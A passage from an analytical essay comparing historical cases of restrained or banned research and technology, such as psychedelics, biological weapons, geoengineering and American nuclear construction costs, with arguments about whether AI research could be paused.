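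In late July 2026 the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects suspended until agencies had published detailed guidance and set up the review body. The review body was due in October and the guidance in November, although another passage of the policy gives agencies until January 2027 to publish the guidance. Projects that do not meet the definition could then resume, while those that do would permanently lose federal support. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted on 17 November that a working group is to explore how to deal with privately funded research.

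There is no public evidence of widespread cheating. A determined scientist can legally turn to private money or foreign laboratories. One of the two ferret experiments took place in Rotterdam, where an American funding ban would stop only work that depends on American money. But many virologists need federal grants for the rest of their research, and even a wealthy donor would have to find a university willing to risk its own funding.

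### Psychedelic drugs

Psychiatrists studied LSD seriously before it became illegal. The Swiss company Sandoz began supplying it to them in the late 1940s, and by the mid-1960s they had published more than a thousand papers on about 40,000 patients. Many of the studies were poor by modern standards, with no control group and no agreed way of measuring improvement.

This work was already in decline before the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which people usually blame for ending it. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on testing drugs in humans, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Sandoz stopped distributing LSD in 1965, as recreational use and bad publicity grew. The 1970 Act put LSD and psilocybin, the active substance in certain mushrooms, in Schedule I, the category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. A United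 Nations convention of 1971 extended similar controls to much of the world.

Neither the Act nor the convention forbade research. An American scientist who wanted to give psilocybin to volunteers needed a special licence, approval from the Food and Drug Administration, a legal supplier, secure storage, a willing university and funding. Any of these could be refused or delayed for years, so cautious scientists chose safer research topics. The classification also tended to perpetuate itself, because the drugs stayed in Schedule I for lack of an accepted medical use, and researchers could establish one only through the large trials that Schedule I made difficult.

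A programme at the Maryland Psychiatric Research Center continued to treat patients with psychedelics until the mid-1970s. After it closed, psychedelic research on humans almost disappeared from the United States for more than a decade. A few scientists continued in Europe, particularly in Switzerland, but they did too little to replace the lost American research.

The ban did far less to stop people from using LSD. Millions kept taking it, and some therapists kept treating patients with it illegally. But an underground therapist could not run a controlled trial, publish the results or ask a regulator to approve the drug. Scientists depend on institutions and on publishing their work, so they are much easier to police than people who take a drug at home.

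Rick Strassman of the University of New Mexico spent about two years getting permission to inject volunteers with DMT, another psychedelic, and began in 1990. In 2006 Roland Griffiths and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a careful study of psilocybin that did much to make the subject respectable again. Private donors paid for most of the early revival. In 2021 Johns Hopkins received what it described as the first NIH grant in more than fifty years to study a classic psychedelic as a treatment. The drugs were still in Schedule I throughout this period, but officials had become more willing to permit research and universities were less afraid to apply.

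The harm done by the lost decades depends on how well the drugs work. In 2012 Teri Krebs and Pål-Ørjan Johansen, two researchers in Norway, reanalysed six old trials of LSD for alcoholism and found that 59% of the patients given a full dose improved, against 38% of the others. More recent results for depression are less dramatic. In 2025 the company Compass Pathways reported that a single dose of synthetic psilocybin had lowered patients' scores by 3.6 points more than a placebo on a 60-point scale.

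Even a very good LSD treatment might not have attracted much investment in 1970, because Sandoz's patents on the drug had expired in 1963 and any company could have sold it once somebody else had paid for the trials. In the funding rule, the captured share s was small, so companies had little reason to fight for a higher q. The case shows that governments can suppress useful research for decades, but it is weaker evidence about research from which large companies expect to profit.

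### Biological weapons

The state was the customer for biological weapons. The United States had developed several by November 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced their use, ordered the stocks destroyed and restricted research to defence. He extended the policy to toxins a few months later. Nixon gave up little of military value, because germs act slowly and unpredictably and the United States already had nuclear weapons. The country also had good reason to discourage poorer countries from developing a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

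The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not explicitly ban research, and it permits work with dangerous organisms for protective or peaceful purposes. Whether work is legal therefore often depends on intention, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb. The convention created no inspectorate. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

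The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it founded Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it.

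Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for about fourteen years, at a cost that would have been hard to hide in a country with a free press and public budgets. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it.

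Weak verification also made it hard for honest countries to prove they were complying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s trying to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats and might expose legitimate military and commercial secrets.

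The ban still had some effect. Most countries never built such weapons, and the United States closed a programme that it had funded for more than 25 years. The Soviet case shows that a government can do forbidden research for years if it controls the laboratories, the budget and the press. The Soviet government did not need to sell or publish the results, so the restraints that ended most psychedelic research hardly applied.

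### Britain's machines and skilled workers

Britain tried to keep the results of research on textile machinery to itself but never tried to stop the research, so its laws are a test of whether one country can prevent others from catching up. In 1718 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, and it later restricted the export of textile tools and machines. In the 1780s it tightened these laws and extended them to models and plans, and to equipment for making iron. A recruiter could be fined £500 for each worker and imprisoned for a year.

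Forbidden machines were hard for customs officers to recognise once smugglers had taken them apart and packed the pieces among other goods. Skilled workers were harder still to stop, because a man could say he was a farm labourer. Samuel Slater did so in 1789, after an apprenticeship in a cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery. He sailed to America without any drawings and rebuilt the machines largely from memory. His backer, the merchant Moses Brown, already owned American copies of English machines but could not get them to work properly. Slater's mill in Rhode Island was spinning cotton by the end of 1790.

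Others did the same in Europe. Johann Gottfried Brügelmann opened a mill with Arkwright-type machinery near Düsseldorf in the 1780s, with help from workers and models obtained secretly from England. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, built wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium from about 1799, and his family's firm became one of the largest engineering companies on the continent. In 1810 the Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell began a two-year visit to Britain, where he studied power looms. He and the mechanic Paul Moody had built a working loom in Massachusetts by 1814.

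The laws probably caused some delay, but it is hard to say how much. Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, 19 years before Slater's. America was at war for much of that time and had few mechanics and little capital, so it would have started late even without the laws. The need for experienced workers may have protected Britain more than the customs officers did.

While Britain restricted machinery exports, its machine makers lost foreign orders to less scrupulous competitors and eventually to foreign manufacturers, many of whom had learned from British emigrants. The machine makers wanted to export, but the cotton industry wanted to keep the restrictions. Parliament repealed the emigration laws in 1824 and began allowing some machinery exports under licence the following year. Smugglers still exported many of the textile machines that could not get a licence. Parliament lifted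 the remaining restrictions in 1843.

This episode, which Erdil and Besiroglu cite, is good evidence that one country struggles to keep a profitable technology from others that want it. But the foreign governments were not trying to stop their own people from using the machines, and several paid or rewarded the smugglers. The episode therefore doesn't show whether a ban would have worked if Britain, France and the United States had all enforced it.

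### Solar geoengineering

Opposition can also hold back research where no general ban exists. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight away from it. The method scientists discuss most would use aircraft to release fine particles high in the atmosphere, imitating the cooling effect of a large volcanic eruption.

*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, estimates that the technology would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and that, by the middle of the century, it would bring the world $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits. On these figures, the world is giving up benefits worth at least 100 times the direct cost. AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, includes the case in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a collection of technologies that people had a strong incentive to develop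 but did not.

Heninger describes opposition to geoengineering at three stages, with opposition at each stage blocking progress to the next. Scientists first avoided the subject, publishing only one or two papers a year before 2006. That year Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay that made the subject respectable, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing a year. Outdoor experiments remained rare because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, funding agencies tended to follow their advice, and environmental groups campaigned against individual projects. Without experiments, no large country was willing to try the technology.

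In 2011, British researchers planned to spray a small amount of water from a balloon one kilometre up, but they cancelled the test in 2012 after arguments over a patent and the lack of rules for such work. A Harvard team wanted to test equipment over northern Sweden in 2021, without releasing any particles. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

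The estimate of trillions of dollars is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that geoengineering would prevent most of the damage from climate change. Nobody has tested it at scale, and it could shift rainfall or damage the ozone layer. If people stopped it suddenly while greenhouse gases were still high, temperatures could rise very quickly. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and more than sixty other scholars called for an international agreement not to use the technology, arguing that nobody could ever fully know its risks. Heninger considers the risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming. He may be right, but that depends partly on what experiments would show, and nobody has done them.

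The incentive for any single country is also much smaller than the benefit to the world. Heninger puts a large country's net gain at around $10 billion a year, which is 1% of his lower estimate for the world and 0.1% of his higher one. A government that went ahead would bear the cost, be blamed for any drought that followed and possibly face a diplomatic crisis, while other countries received most of the benefit. Its reluctance is therefore weaker evidence that people can resist enormous rewards than it would be if one country stood to gain the full amount.

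In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £56.8 million for research on cooling the climate, including several small outdoor experiments, and the start-up Stardust Solutions raised $60 million from private investors. The same year, Florida made it a crime to release substances into the air to alter the weather, temperature or sunlight, following a ban in Tennessee in 2024. Researchers now have more money available than before, but in some places they face bans as well as protests.

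### The six cases compared

| Case | Scope | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment, worldwide and voluntary; then rules for NIH-funded institutions | About seven months; the rules still apply | Resumed, with a little evasion and displacement |
| Gain-of-function research | Federally funded work on three types of virus; from 2025, a much wider range of pathogens | 38 months from 2014; suspended again in May 2025 | Resumed in 2017; federally funded work partly suppressed since 2025 |
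| Psychedelic drugs | Licences and controls in the United States and most other countries, without a ban on research | American research on humans nearly absent from the late 1970s to 1990 | Suppressed, then resumed |
| Biological weapons | Development, production and stockpiling, in all countries that joined the convention | Since 1975 | Suppressed in most countries; evaded by the Soviet Union on a huge scale |
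| British machinery and skilled workers | Export of machines and plans, and emigration of skilled workers, from one country | 1718 to 1824 for workers; 1750 to 1843 for machinery | Evaded; the industry spread abroad |
| Solar geoengineering | Mainly outdoor experiments, through opposition and lack of funds; some local bans | Decades, easing somewhat since 2006 | Outdoor experiments largely suppressed; other research continued |

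## How regulation and cost together stopped nuclear construction

The United States never banned nuclear power nationally, but according to AI Impacts, no American reactor begun between 1978 and 2013 was ever finished. Reactors had become too expensive, partly because safety rules kept changing. In the funding rule, regulation raised the cost C, while the chance q that a plant would get permission stayed well above zero.

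Although new construction stopped, companies finished many of the reactors they had already started, so American nuclear generation more than doubled by 1990. Nuclear power still supplies about a fifth of the country's electricity. Research also continued. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor received its first design certification in 2006, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025).

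### From a new rule to a larger debt

According to a 1981 count by the energy economist Charles Komanoff, the number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) explains that the new rules were so expensive to follow because many applied to plants that were already half built.

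Suppose a new rule means a pipe has to pass through a steel beam. If the beam exists only on paper, an engineer draws a hole in it. If it is already in place, workers have to cut and strengthen it, or the engineer has to reroute the pipe, which may then get in the way of something else. Other crews wait while this happens, and a nuclear site can employ up to 5,000 construction workers. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, even a small adjustment needed an engineer's evaluation, a new drawing and formal approval. Each adjustment took days or weeks, and there were thousands of them.

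Delay is expensive even when nobody is working, because the company owes interest on the money it has borrowed, which is most of what it has spent, and has no electricity to sell. Suppose it borrows $1 billion at 10% annual interest and spends it evenly over the construction period. It owes about $1.3 billion when the plant opens if construction takes five years, and about $1.9 billion if the same work takes twelve. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s.

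Some of the rules had good reasons. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a reactor near California's San Andreas fault. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led to new fire standards after it burned the cables of several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that nobody knows whether the expensive safety measures as a whole are worth their cost.

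### What American reactors cost

Researchers usually compare reactors by *overnight cost* per kilowatt (kW) of capacity. Overnight cost is the cost of construction without interest, as if the plant were built overnight.

*A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007) examined 99 American reactors and warned that some cost forecasts for the next generation were far below what earlier plants had typically cost. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises the overnight costs that Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus later collected for 349 reactors in seven countries. In 2010 dollars, American plants begun in the late 1960s cost about $1,000 per kW or less, and those begun ten years later cost about nine times as much.

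Many people blame the halt in nuclear construction on the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Pielke (2026) reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the reactors under construction at the time had a median overnight cost (the cost excluding interest during construction) 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and took 2.2 times as long to build. He attributes the difference to changes that regulators ordered after the accident.

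Later nuclear plants would probably have cost more even without the Three Mile Island accident, because costs were already climbing steeply. According to the Cato Institute, costs rose by 190% among the 48 reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. Some plants also suffered less than others after the accident. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kW.

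Lovering and her colleagues concluded that rising cost is not inherent to nuclear technology. Two replies disputed this. In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues object that overnight costs leave out interest, which averaged 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor. In their own data, nuclear plants exceeded their budgets by 117% on average, compared with 71% for hydroelectric dams, 13% for plants that burn fuels such as coal and gas, and 1% for solar farms. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) add that overnight costs rose from the 1970s onwards in every country in the data except South Korea.

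The objection about interest is good, particularly since delay was one of the main ways regulation raised costs. But neither side disputes that American costs rose enormously.

### How much of the increase came from safety rules

Estimates of how much of the cost increase came from regulation differ widely, partly because they cover different years and different parts of the plant. A 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress found that new regulation raised the cost of a plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. If that is right, regulation caused most of the increase in those years.

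Eash-Gates and colleagues studied a later period and found that 72% of the increase in overnight cost between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the materials, equipment and labour that went directly into the plant. According to a government database from the time, much of this was due to the growth of safety rules, along with constant redesign, inflexible quality checks and low morale. Nobody has worked out how much of the 72% each cause explains.

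They could separate the causes only for the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. They attribute the increase in its direct cost between 1976 and 2017 roughly as follows:

| Cause | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction | 30% |
| Research and redesign, for safety and other purposes | 30% |
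| Worsening performance on site that no rule directly required | 40% |

The first figure, 30%, applies to one building, whose direct costs were 3% to 4% of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987. People often quote it as regulation's share of the cost of a whole plant, as Institute for Progress does. The 30% leaves out any redesign done for safety and any loss of morale the rules caused indirectly, so regulation's share of the building's cost was probably higher.

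Falling productivity was the other large cause. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of concrete a worker installed per hour fell by half, and the amount of steel fell by 40%. Productivity was declining throughout American construction, but five to six times faster at nuclear plants. In a 1980 survey, workers reported losing 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and waiting for other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. New rules could explain much of the repeated work, but the missing materials and tools were more likely the fault of management.

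Building the same design again did not usually lower costs either. Eash-Gates and colleagues looked at four standard American designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

### Why the buyers gave up

Electricity companies did not need reactors, because coal plants produced the same electricity. Multinational Monitor (1986) reports that a nuclear plant could cost 20% to 40% more to build than a coal plant and still break even, because its fuel was cheaper. If a coal plant cost $1,000 per kW, a reactor had to cost less than about $1,400. Coal plants were also becoming more expensive, but more slowly than reactors.

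Demand weakened at the same time. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it in ten years. At 3%, it would grow by only about a third, and a company that had ordered a reactor expecting 7% would no longer need it. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists five main causes: slower growth in demand since 1974, difficulty in raising money, slow regulation, doubts about nuclear power and construction problems.

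Many companies had changed their minds about building nuclear plants well before the Three Mile Island accident. In the second half of 1974 they postponed about half of all nuclear projects, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Koomey and colleagues report that 40% of American nuclear cancellations came before the accident.

By 1983, companies had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them, according to the trade magazine POWER. The worst failure was in Washington State, where the estimated cost of several plants rose from $4.1 billion to more than $24 billion and their owner defaulted on $2 billion of bonds. The owner also postponed a reactor that was 60% complete, after spending $2.1 billion on it. The Office of Technology Assessment, another research office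 of Congress, called nuclear power "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider".

### Countries that kept building

South Korea began by importing reactors. In 1984 it started a programme to build one standard design repeatedly, and a single state-owned company now builds and runs the plants. Pielke compares its overnight costs with those of other countries, mostly using the data that Lovering and her colleagues collected:

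| Country | Earlier reactors (2010 dollars per kW) | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000, begun in the 1960s | Up to nearly $11,000, finished after Three Mile Island |
| Japan | $1,300 to $2,400, begun by the late 1970s | $2,200 to $5,700, begun between the 1980s and 2004 |
| South Korea | About $3,500, begun in 1972 | $1,690, begun in 1997; $1,762 to $2,061, begun between 2008 and 2013 |

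The South Korean figures come from the company, and no independent auditor has checked them. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the 2016 study gives the number of South Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places, and they suspect that some of the costs are estimates for unfinished plants. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but South Korea undoubtedly kept building reactors long after American companies had stopped ordering them.

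*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He et al., 2025) finds that the cost of building nuclear plants in China has halved since 2000, mainly because the country standardised its designs and learned to make the parts itself. China generated no nuclear electricity before 1993, but in 2025 it generated 62% as much as the United States.

Wages in both countries are lower than in America, and natural gas is more expensive, so nuclear power can compete with it more easily. The Cato Institute estimates that a reactor there still costs two to three times as much to build as a coal plant of the same capacity. A government that wants reactors for energy security can accept the extra cost more easily than a private company can.

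Nuclear construction therefore stalled for decades in the United States while it continued elsewhere, partly with technology that American companies had developed. South Korea's first commercial reactor was a Westinghouse design.

### Countries that chose to stop

Italy and Germany closed working reactors by political decision. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government wanted to build new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

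Germany decided to phase out its reactors after Fukushima and closed the last of them in April 2023. Higher costs had already helped stop new construction, and no company had begun a German reactor after 1982. The political decision closed plants that were already paid for, which rising construction costs alone would not have done.

AI Impacts estimates that closing the first half of Germany's nuclear plants each year added $1.6 billion to the cost of producing electricity, caused $1.8 billion in climate damage, and killed about 1,100 people through air pollution from the replacement plants. It puts the benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and accident risks at about $0.2 billion a year.

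### What the United States gave up

AI Impacts imagines that regulation had allowed nuclear power to become cheap in the United States, and that nuclear power had replaced another fifth of the country's electricity supply, about 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The calculation starts from a price of $150 per megawatt-hour for American nuclear electricity, of which $120, or 80%, is construction. South Korean construction costs about a quarter as much, which would reduce the $120 to $30 and the total to $60. After comparing several such estimates, AI Impacts assumes that nuclear electricity could be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal and cost about the same as gas.

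| | If nuclear replaced coal | If nuclear replaced gas |
|---|---|---|
| Direct saving per year | $16 billion | Little or none |
| Climate damage avoided per year | About $30 billion | About $20 billion |
| Deaths avoided per year | About 20,000 | About 2,000 |

The estimate depends heavily on the disputed South Korean costs and on which fuel nuclear power would have replaced. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022, mostly because of cheap gas, so the coal column fits the past better than the present. But even the lower figures for lives and climate are large.

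Very little of this value would have gone to the companies that had to pay for the reactors. They could not charge anyone for cleaner air, and the direct saving of $16 billion was only about 4% of the country's spending on electricity. As with LSD, investors therefore lost little profit even though the country went without large public benefits for decades.

### Whether the stall can be reversed

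Several features made nuclear power easy to stall. A reactor could take up to fifteen years to start earning money, and during that time a new rule, a rise in interest rates or a fall in demand could ruin the investment. It also needed a large site that protesters could find and inspectors could visit every day. And when a company abandoned a reactor, its customers could still get electricity from coal or gas.

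The long gap then made construction harder to restart. Georgia Power cancelled two planned reactors at its Vogtle site in 1974 and began building two new ones there in 2013. They opened in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion. The government blames an inexperienced workforce, along with faulty parts and an unfinished design. The owners of a similar project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

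Demand from data centres has since given American companies a new reason to want nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 and was due to be restarted by its owner. A large customer can bring back an existing plant, but building a new one is much harder. The second of the new Vogtle reactors cost less than the first, so American builders can evidently relearn the work. According to Pielke, the Department of Energy thinks it would take orders for at least five to ten identical reactors to bring costs down substantially, and somebody would have to pay for the expensive early ones.

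## What the historical cases imply for AI

Historical cases are useful for judging whether governments can stop AI research only if the technologies resembled AI in the features that made restraint succeed or fail. Without that test, anyone could find an example to support either answer. American companies stopped ordering reactors, and nobody has built a 40 TeV collider, but smugglers carried English spinning machines abroad, and the Soviet Union made biological weapons in secret.

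### How common restraint is

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint in developing technology is ordinary, although people who call AI research unstoppable often treat it as a rare exception. She lists about ten areas, from medical trials to genetically modified food, where worries about safety or ethics seem to have greatly slowed valuable work. She also notes that countries barely pursue human genetic engineering, although they have not explicitly agreed to avoid it and she thinks it would make them more competitive.

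In one of Grace's examples, nobody opposed the technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

Penicillin languished while its value was unproven, but development sped up soon after a team at Oxford showed in 1940 that it cured infected mice. The British and American governments backed it heavily, and American factories had made more than two million doses by the Normandy landings of June 1944. AI's value is already proven, since customers pay tens of billions of dollars a year for it.

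Her example of strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, has a related weakness. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. But nearly two decades after they lifted the ban, there was still no approved vaccine, so nobody can say how many of those deaths the ban caused.

Grace is more convincing in arguing that people tend to treat a pause as worthless once they realise it can't last forever, and an economic incentive as unlimited once they find one. Incentives are finite, and a government can sometimes outweigh them.

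Restraint may also be more common than it looks. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people forget weapons that were planned but never built, such as Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. When people hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which he says need much more analysis.

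That analysis could shorten the list considerably. His essay counts the end of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative as an example, although researchers continued much of the work under other names. It also attributes the early decline of electric cars to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel further. Maas accepts that motives are hard to disentangle, and he doesn't claim that restraining AI would be easy. Past projects were easier to abandon when they needed years of development before making any profit, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

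### What held the technologies back

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws general lessons from Jeffrey Heninger's studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. Challenge trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had already approved several.

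Fear of disgrace seems to have mattered as much as the law. A drug company that violated medical ethics by infecting volunteers would have lost its standing with the doctors and regulators it depended on, which is much worse than a fine. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for a cure that never arrived.

Restraint can become self-reinforcing, because industries usually learn to make things cheaply by making a lot of them. If each doubling of total output cuts a product's cost by 20%, ten doublings reduce it to about 11% of the original, but two reduce it only to 64%. If opposition allows only two doublings, critics can fairly call the product uncompetitive.

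AI Impacts expects the lesson about the power of social norms to apply to AI better than the other lessons, but with two difficulties. The taboo on geoengineering took hold in a tiny field, whereas many people have already built careers in AI. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training a model or updating a search engine. The lesson about learning is also doubtful, because a developer might improve a dangerous system without selling it. Limits on sales would still hurt a company like Anthropic, which needs growing revenue to pay for the computing it has ordered.

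In all three cases, the main uncertainty is who could have captured the value. The technologies were worth hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars to the world, but AI Impacts does not know whether the incentive for the people who had to act was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. It expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could have captured the value of nuclear power or geoengineering.

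Heninger drew a bolder conclusion in 2023, that a long halt to AI research could be as undramatic as the one in American nuclear power. For decades after 1978, the United States opened no newly ordered reactor. This happened without a nuclear war or a police state. The rules tightened, the industry stalled and the rest of the economy kept growing. Innovation depends on a few clusters of companies and skilled people that are hard to rebuild elsewhere, so a ban that destroyed one might end its research instead of moving it. Heninger also expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically once money and talent have left. He claims good evidence for pauses of about fifty years, but much less for pauses of a thousand.

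Critics of his argument reply that a developer can train and sell a model in about a year, while a reactor takes a decade or more to earn anything, so companies would fight much harder for AI. They also point out that his examples leave out failed bans, especially on activities that are cheap and easy to hide. Cheap automated surveillance might let future governments enforce bans that were impossible before, which would make past cases a poor guide.

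The objection about payback is hard to answer. China also has an AI industry, so destroying the Californian cluster would not leave the world without one. But Heninger's supporters can reply that most policymakers don't believe in explosive growth. An extra percentage point of growth a year makes an economy about 10% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, while growth of 30% a year would make it nearly fourteen times its original size. A government that expects the smaller gain might give it up, as governments have given up other gains.

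### Whether any past technology promised as much

Few technologies have offered returns as large as those investors and economists imagine for AI, so past restraint may be a poor guide to whether AI can be restrained. Erdil and Besiroglu find hardly any technologies that could have raised output tenfold, and so hardly any record of attempts to regulate one. Their closest precedents are early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. They know of no compelling evidence that regulation could have done much more than delay the growth that followed. But nobody attempted a worldwide ban on either, so these cases don't show whether such a ban could have worked.

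Barnett and colleagues think the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. They also cite the printing press, which Catholic monarchies failed to control, and strong encryption, which the American government tried to restrict in the 1990s, an effort that collapsed within five years. Encryption is a good comparison for a finished AI model, which anyone can copy once it is public, but not for a frontier training run, which needs thousands of chips.

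Researchers disagree about whether the most advanced AI has a substitute. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argues that AI people can understand and control could provide nearly all the benefits they want, without machines that surpass humans in general. If he is right, a government that banned only the most capable systems would give up a small part of V. Barnett and colleagues expect machines that replace workers entirely to be far more competitive than machines that assist them, in which case the ban would give up most of V. The difference is hard to measure before somebody builds the systems.

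Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has argued that general-purpose technologies such as electricity spread by default. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, objects that individual tinkerers developed many of these technologies, while a handful of very large companies build frontier AI. Spread can also take centuries. One of Suleyman's examples of failed resistance is the Ottoman Empire, which had no printing press until 1727, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. His claim is also partly circular, because people call a technology general-purpose only once they expect it to spread through the economy. If a government had suppressed a technology early, people would probably not call it general-purpose.

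Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. Grace and Barnett's dispute fits this description well. They agree that nuclear power stalled and that nobody has cloned a human, but disagree about whether AI belongs in the same group.

### Nuclear weapons as a comparison

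Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with nuclear weapons instead of nuclear power because of countries' incentives to develop them. A country may pay more for electricity if it lacks nuclear power, but without nuclear weapons it may be at the mercy of a country that has them. They think AI could bring an overwhelming military advantage as well as far greater economic value than nuclear energy.

Nuclear weapons spread despite controls, but slowly and to few countries. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now, and the most recent, North Korea, first tested one in 2006. According to Maas, governments undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If nine of these led to today's arsenals, governments abandoned 71% to 76%, though some were only ever considered.

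Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s but formally gave up its programme in 1968. Harrison attributes the decision to cost, public opposition and doubts that a small arsenal would deter anyone. Countries such as West Germany and South Korea relied on American protection instead of weapons of their own. A country without a frontier developer might likewise be content to rent AI from an ally.

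This record offers much more hope for limiting the number of countries with advanced AI than for halting AI research. Controls kept most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but the leading countries continued to develop them. The United States went from its first atomic bomb in 1945 to a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union was close behind. A similar outcome for AI would leave a few countries doing the research as fast as they could.

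The large nuclear powers eventually accepted a limit on one kind of experiment, the explosive nuclear test. The United States stopped testing in 1992 and went more than thirty years without a test, and the others had stopped by the end of 1996. But by then they had carried out about two thousand tests between them, and they could keep their weapons and study them by computer simulation.

The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, came closer to a halt. It would have given an international body control of the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once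 each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If the country with the best AI proposed a halt, its rival might also object to it as an attempt to preserve dominance.

An article in The Guardian calls even the first atomic bomb an unlikely outcome, because a mistaken belief that Germany was ahead motivated the American project. Without that mistake, the bomb might have come years later. But British and Soviet physicists also knew it was possible, so somebody would probably have built one during the Cold War.

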